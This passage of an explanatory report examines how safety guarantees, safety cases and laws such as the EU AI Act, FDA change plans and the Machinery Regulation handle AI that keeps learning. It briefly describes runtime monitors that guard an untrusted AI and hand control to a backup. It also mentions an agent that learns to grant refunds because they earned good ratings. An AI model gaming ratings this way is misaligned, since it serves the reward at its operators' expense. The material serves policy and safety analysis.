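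(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee holds for 1,000 steps with about 90 per cent confidence. A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour, and the same error rate would leave almost no guarantee. For 99 per cent confidence over the hour, the error rate would have to be about one in 18 million per step.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because an AI might be able to predict the results of one harmful plan even in a world too complex for anyone to rule out every such plan.

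Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make the beliefs more accurate.

Defining harm may be even harder than modelling the world. A measurable substitute can work well in ordinary situations and fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that developers can often specify something narrower, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can also specify the safety of a whole system when they can't do so for its parts. For example, nobody can define mathematically which camera images show a pedestrian, but a rule can require a self-driving car not to hit pedestrians.

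Their own examples show where this gets difficult. For translating a program into another language, the specification requires the new version to do the same thing as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. For household robots, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", an aim that a verifier could not check. The hazards that vision-language-action models miss, such as handing a baby the wrong object, fall under this second kind of specification.

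A proof also covers only what somebody modelled. If a pipe bursts and water leaves the tank at 60 litres a minute, the approved plan will take the level below 200 litres after about 13 minutes, even though the proof is correct. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. ARIA's call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, bad configuration, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that attacks through software alone account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

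Proponents accept this limit and add other protections. Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system as it runs and hand control to a trusted backup when the world model appears to be wrong. A demand meter on the tank could detect the burst pipe within a minute or so. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer their simple guards. The two approaches are similar, though, since a verifier with a monitor and a backup is also a guard around an untrusted AI. They differ mainly in how much of the world someone has to model.

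### Weaker guarantees

When engineers can't fully prove what effects a system will have, they can sometimes prove properties of the neural network itself, such as that it still recognises a particular stop sign after any slight change in brightness. In the most common type of network, each unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. An exact method may have to consider both cases for every unit, which gives about a million billion combinations for 50 units. Good software can rule out most of them.

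Faster methods calculate a range for each unit, as the verifier did for the tank, but they discard information about how units are related. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify. The proof also applies only until the weights are next updated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that, without a world model, it covers the network's output but not what happens next. For example, a car can recognise a stop sign but still fail to stop.

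Ammann's plan describes a more promising method for controllers, the neural certificate. Engineers train a second network to produce a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If they can prove that it always falls, they know the system will settle. Such a quantity is hard to find but much easier to check.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a statistical guarantee without access to the model's internals. Suppose a robot predicts its own stopping distance. Engineers record the size of its error in 99 runs, and the 95th smallest is 12 centimetres. The error in the next run then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being 12 centimetres or less, provided the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Under that condition, the new error is equally likely to take any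 of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 95.

The 95 per cent is an average over the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected, and the true figure for a particular set could easily be 92. It is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of runs take place on wet floors, the robot could meet the limit every time on dry floors and only half the time on wet ones.

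A system that keeps learning violates the assumption of exchangeability, because the first 99 errors come from an older version of the system. Brake wear has the same effect even if the software never changes. The engineers can collect 99 new runs after each update, which takes much less work than thousands of safety tests, but a 99.9 per cent guarantee needs at least 999 runs. If they limit how far the system drifts from the version they calibrated, and the mix of inputs stays the same, the guarantee weakens by no more than that limit.

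A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine a proof about the checker, test results for the sensors and a conformal bound on the robot's predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that critical industries need more than tests because they often aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure.

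A safety case for a changing system should also have expiry conditions. For the tank, it might expire if demand goes outside 15 to 25 litres a minute, if someone replaces the pump, or if nobody has checked the level sensor for a year. For an AI that learns, it could expire with the next change to the weights or when the memory exceeds the size evaluators tested.

Some safety arguments stop holding without a clear sign. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, cites a template for arguing that a model is safe because it can't carry out harmful cyberattacks. This argument fails once the model becomes capable enough, and a model that keeps learning could reach that point between two tests. The safety case therefore needs an earlier limit that the operator can measure, such as a date or a number of updates.

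The operator also has to decide in advance what the system will do when its safety case lapses. If the pump stopped with 500 litres in the tank, the households could drain it to its lower limit in 12 minutes.

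## How do laws and standards treat AI that changes or moves?

An operator can write expiry conditions into a safety case, but most rules for AI are written for products that do not change after approval. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects two problems if models start to learn from their users. Regulators will struggle to identify the models that need rules, because there could be at least as many versions as users. Courts will also find it harder to decide who should pay for harm.

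Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer who prevents a model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it, and over time it learns from that use to discriminate illegally. The agent caused this unintentionally and probably had no way to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Today the same company usually has both the expertise and the control, which makes AI laboratories a convenient target for regulation.

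### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows for one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy and human oversight.

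A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a change of "software architecture" as an example. A provider that replaced an ordinary language model with a spiking one would therefore probably need a new assessment.

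Under Article 43, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the original assessment and described in the technical documentation. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and wants to retrain it every month. It could state in advance that it will use only the latest twelve months of applications, that accuracy on a fixed test will stay above 90 per cent, and that shortlisting rates for men and women will stay within 3 percentage points of each other. A monthly version that meets these terms needs no new assessment. The company would probably need one if it added analysis of applicants' videos, which the plan doesn't mention.

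How strict the exception is depends on the plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, providers also carry out that assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write and approve a permissive plan, and nobody outside the company might examine it until something went wrong.

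Article 15 also requires developers of learning systems to minimize "feedback loops", in which a system's biased results shape the data it works with later. This would apply to a recruitment tool that retrains on the people it previously recommended. It might also apply to an agent that learns to grant refunds because its past refunds earned good ratings, if the agent counted as high-risk.

Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. Suppose the alarms are less sensitive for patients whose estimated risk is below 10 per cent. After a planned update, the first system lowers one patient's estimate from 12 to 9 per cent. The second system now monitors that patient less closely, although nobody has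 changed it. Its maker tested it with the first system's old estimates. Each system on its own may still comply with the Act.

General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT fit these rules poorly. Most have had no conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to measure changes against. A company that turns one into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's obligations. But if an agent starts to rank applicants while carrying out a broader task, nobody has chosen that use, and CERRE says the rule on changes of purpose isn't well suited to such cases.

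The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on sale by then will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. It is debatable whether a system that has learned a great deal since its release has changed its design.

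### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have more practical experience with planned changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer usually must file a new submission for a significant change. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device.

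The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

If a modification is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This approach is far better suited to a device that reads scans than to a general assistant that might learn anything.

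Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. Its makers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular patient groups.

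The fixed targets matter because small losses can add up. If a plan required only that each version be no more than 2 percentage points less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points. A fixed target prevents this, as does a limit on drift measured from the evaluated checkpoint. American law has a similar safeguard. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as the FDA first authorised it, before any changes under that device's plan. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, manufacturers can compare new devices with that version instead.

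The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically, a process it calls "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider plans for these devices, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI (unrelated to the robot filter of the same name), reports that devices on the market generally don't change by themselves. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event.

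Few manufacturers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way to notify users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

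A proposed reform would add similar plans to the EU's medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes this but warns that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer already expects, and these are often impossible to predict for a new kind of device. Under the current rules, the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell static models, which can become less accurate, and therefore less safe, as patients and medical practice change.

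### Robots and "self-evolving" machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most robots sold there, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with built-in systems of this kind that ensure a safety function.

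The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that stop learning after training. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of a camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a hand could avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing the system's weights. Almost any neural network with a safety function would need an assessment on the broad reading.

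The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, in the wording quoted by IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy. This would cover a robot designed to move faster as it gains experience. It might not cover one that learns to ignore grip limits, since nobody intended that.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to AI systems that their makers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that serve only automation or convenience.

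A vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves a robot arm may therefore fall outside the strictest rules, even though they cover the camera system that stops the arm. Runtime assurance also treats the model that moves the arm separately from the system that stops it. This works for collisions but does not cover unsafe decisions, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

Technical standards assume the same division. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets four levels of reliability. At the third, a system in continuous use may have at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years with one robot. Engineers instead rely mainly on components with known failure rates and a strictly controlled design process, neither of which helps much in predicting what a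 neural network will do with an unfamiliar image. The software part of the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels, and against systems that reconfigure themselves as they run.

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, requires safety functions such as emergency stops and sets reliability requirements for the controls that carry them out. A manufacturer can put a vision-language-action (VLA) model in such a robot if those functions work independently of the model. Changing the AI's design would then leave the safety functions intact, provided the robot's speed, reach and load stay within the limits those functions were designed for. The standard doesn't cover household robots, which encounter more untrained people and more unfamiliar objects.

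### Counting computation

Lawmakers have looked for a way to classify general-purpose models before anyone knows how people will use them. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26.

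Engineers estimate the computation used in training an ordinary language model as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. This measure is useful because companies can calculate it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, companies are expected to know before they finish developing a model whether it will cross the threshold.

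Training computation is a weaker measure when a model keeps learning after release. If the same model kept learning from 10 billion tokens of use a day, it would reach 10^25 operations in about five and a half months. Legally, it might never reach that total, because the Act's preamble describes training computation as work to improve a model before deployment. SB 53 counts later training that the developer applies to a model, but probably not learning on a customer's own computer.

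Small models that improve with use are a bigger problem. Training a model with one billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 per cent of the EU's threshold. A column in Mint by Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, describes an experiment in which a model of this size at first solved none of the puzzles in a test. After writing its own training notes and updating its weights, it solved over 70 per cent. Matthan suggests that a small model trained continuously in a law firm could become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals. The experiment tested only a narrow set of puzzles, so it doesn't show that small models could acquire the broad abilities that worry regulators most.

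Spiking chips don't always perform the kinds of operation that AI laws count. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers any mathematical operation "involving floating-point numbers", so it excludes the whole-number additions that spikes can trigger on a chip. California also counts operations on whole numbers, so its law would cover digital spiking chips. Analogue chips perform neither kind of operation. For now this hardly matters, because developers train the largest spiking language models on ordinary graphics chips.

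The EU has some ways to correct the count. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, and must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. But the Commission would have to find out that a small model had learned something dangerous on a customer's computer before it could designate that model.

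### Commitments that apply to companies

Some rules apply to the developer as an organisation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

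None of the commitments that Reuters describes specifies an architecture. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A company that switched from language models to brain-like AI would still be committed to having a safety team and an auditor. How much the audits achieve will depend on the January standards. If these require only a test of each model before release, they will have the same weakness as rules based on a finished product.

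Wilf-Townsend points out that rules for companies focus on how developers behave while they build a model, and would miss changes that users make later. SB 53 also identifies the companies it covers partly by how much computation they use for training, so a company that built only small learning models could fall outside the law.

### Which rules would survive a change of design?

| Rule applies to | Example | Why it might survive | Where it might fail |
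|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations | Powerful models may still need a great deal of training | Learning after release, small specialised models, analogue chips |
| The company | Safety teams and outside auditors | The company stays the same when its product changes | Changes made by users, and companies too small to be covered |
| The use | The AI Act's rules on recruitment tools | Ranking job applicants has the same effects whatever does it | Agents that nobody assigned to a particular use |
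| The outcome | Liability for injuries | An injury is the same whatever caused it | Harm that nobody can trace, afford or undo |

Rules on uses and outcomes depend least on an AI's design, for the same reason that limits on its actions do. But outcome rules are enforced through fines or lawsuits after harm occurs. They therefore work best where the harm is limited and the person responsible can pay, and would be of little use after a biological attack.

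They also require someone to decide who is responsible. Matthan compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability eventually ended at the household's meter. Matthan argues that once a developer has built safeguards that survive further learning, whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable, meaning responsible for any harm however careful they were. This would give deployers a strong reason to be cautious, but nobody has yet shown that refusals in a large model survive months of learning from live users, so developers could not currently meet Matthan's condition. Unlike a householder, who can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring, a deployer such as an insurance agent can't hire anyone who could reliably find what a model has learned in its weights.

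The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arises later from software or updates under its control, but someone who substantially modifies the product outside that control can become liable as its manufacturer. How this applies is fairly clear for a company that deliberately retrains a robot, but much less clear for a family whose robot learns from watching them cook. The Directive covers injuries and damage to property but not discrimination alone, so it wouldn't help the clients in Wilf-Townsend's insurance example.

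### The case against writing rules early

Any rule for a technology that doesn't yet exist relies on a forecast. Wilf-Townsend accepts that general-purpose models may never learn continually, or may do it harmlessly, perhaps gaining little more than a better memory. In either case, rules written now could add costs without preventing any harm. Some would also cause harm. For example, monitoring every user's copy of a model would expose a great deal of private information.

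These laws provide some evidence for this objection. The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" was meant for future machines, and manufacturers still can't tell whether it covers the ones they already make. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready, then had to postpone the rules because compliance had become more burdensome than expected. American manufacturers have been able to use change plans for several years, but few have done so.

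Waiting is also risky because companies will design learning products around whatever rules exist when they start. A developer that has already sold a million robots without activity logs or a way to restore an earlier version may not be able to add these features cheaply. Wilf-Townsend also warns against relying on the belief that "the technology will never get that good", because AI has often surpassed such predictions.

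The objection is strongest against rules that describe a future design in detail, and weaker against requirements to report injuries or keep an earlier version available, which are useful for today's products too. Lawmakers can also allow for new designs without describing them. For example, the Digital Omnibus lists codes for different kinds of AI system, and organisations applying to assess high-risk AI must use them to state which kinds they can assess. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, and another covers "other emerging AI technologies".
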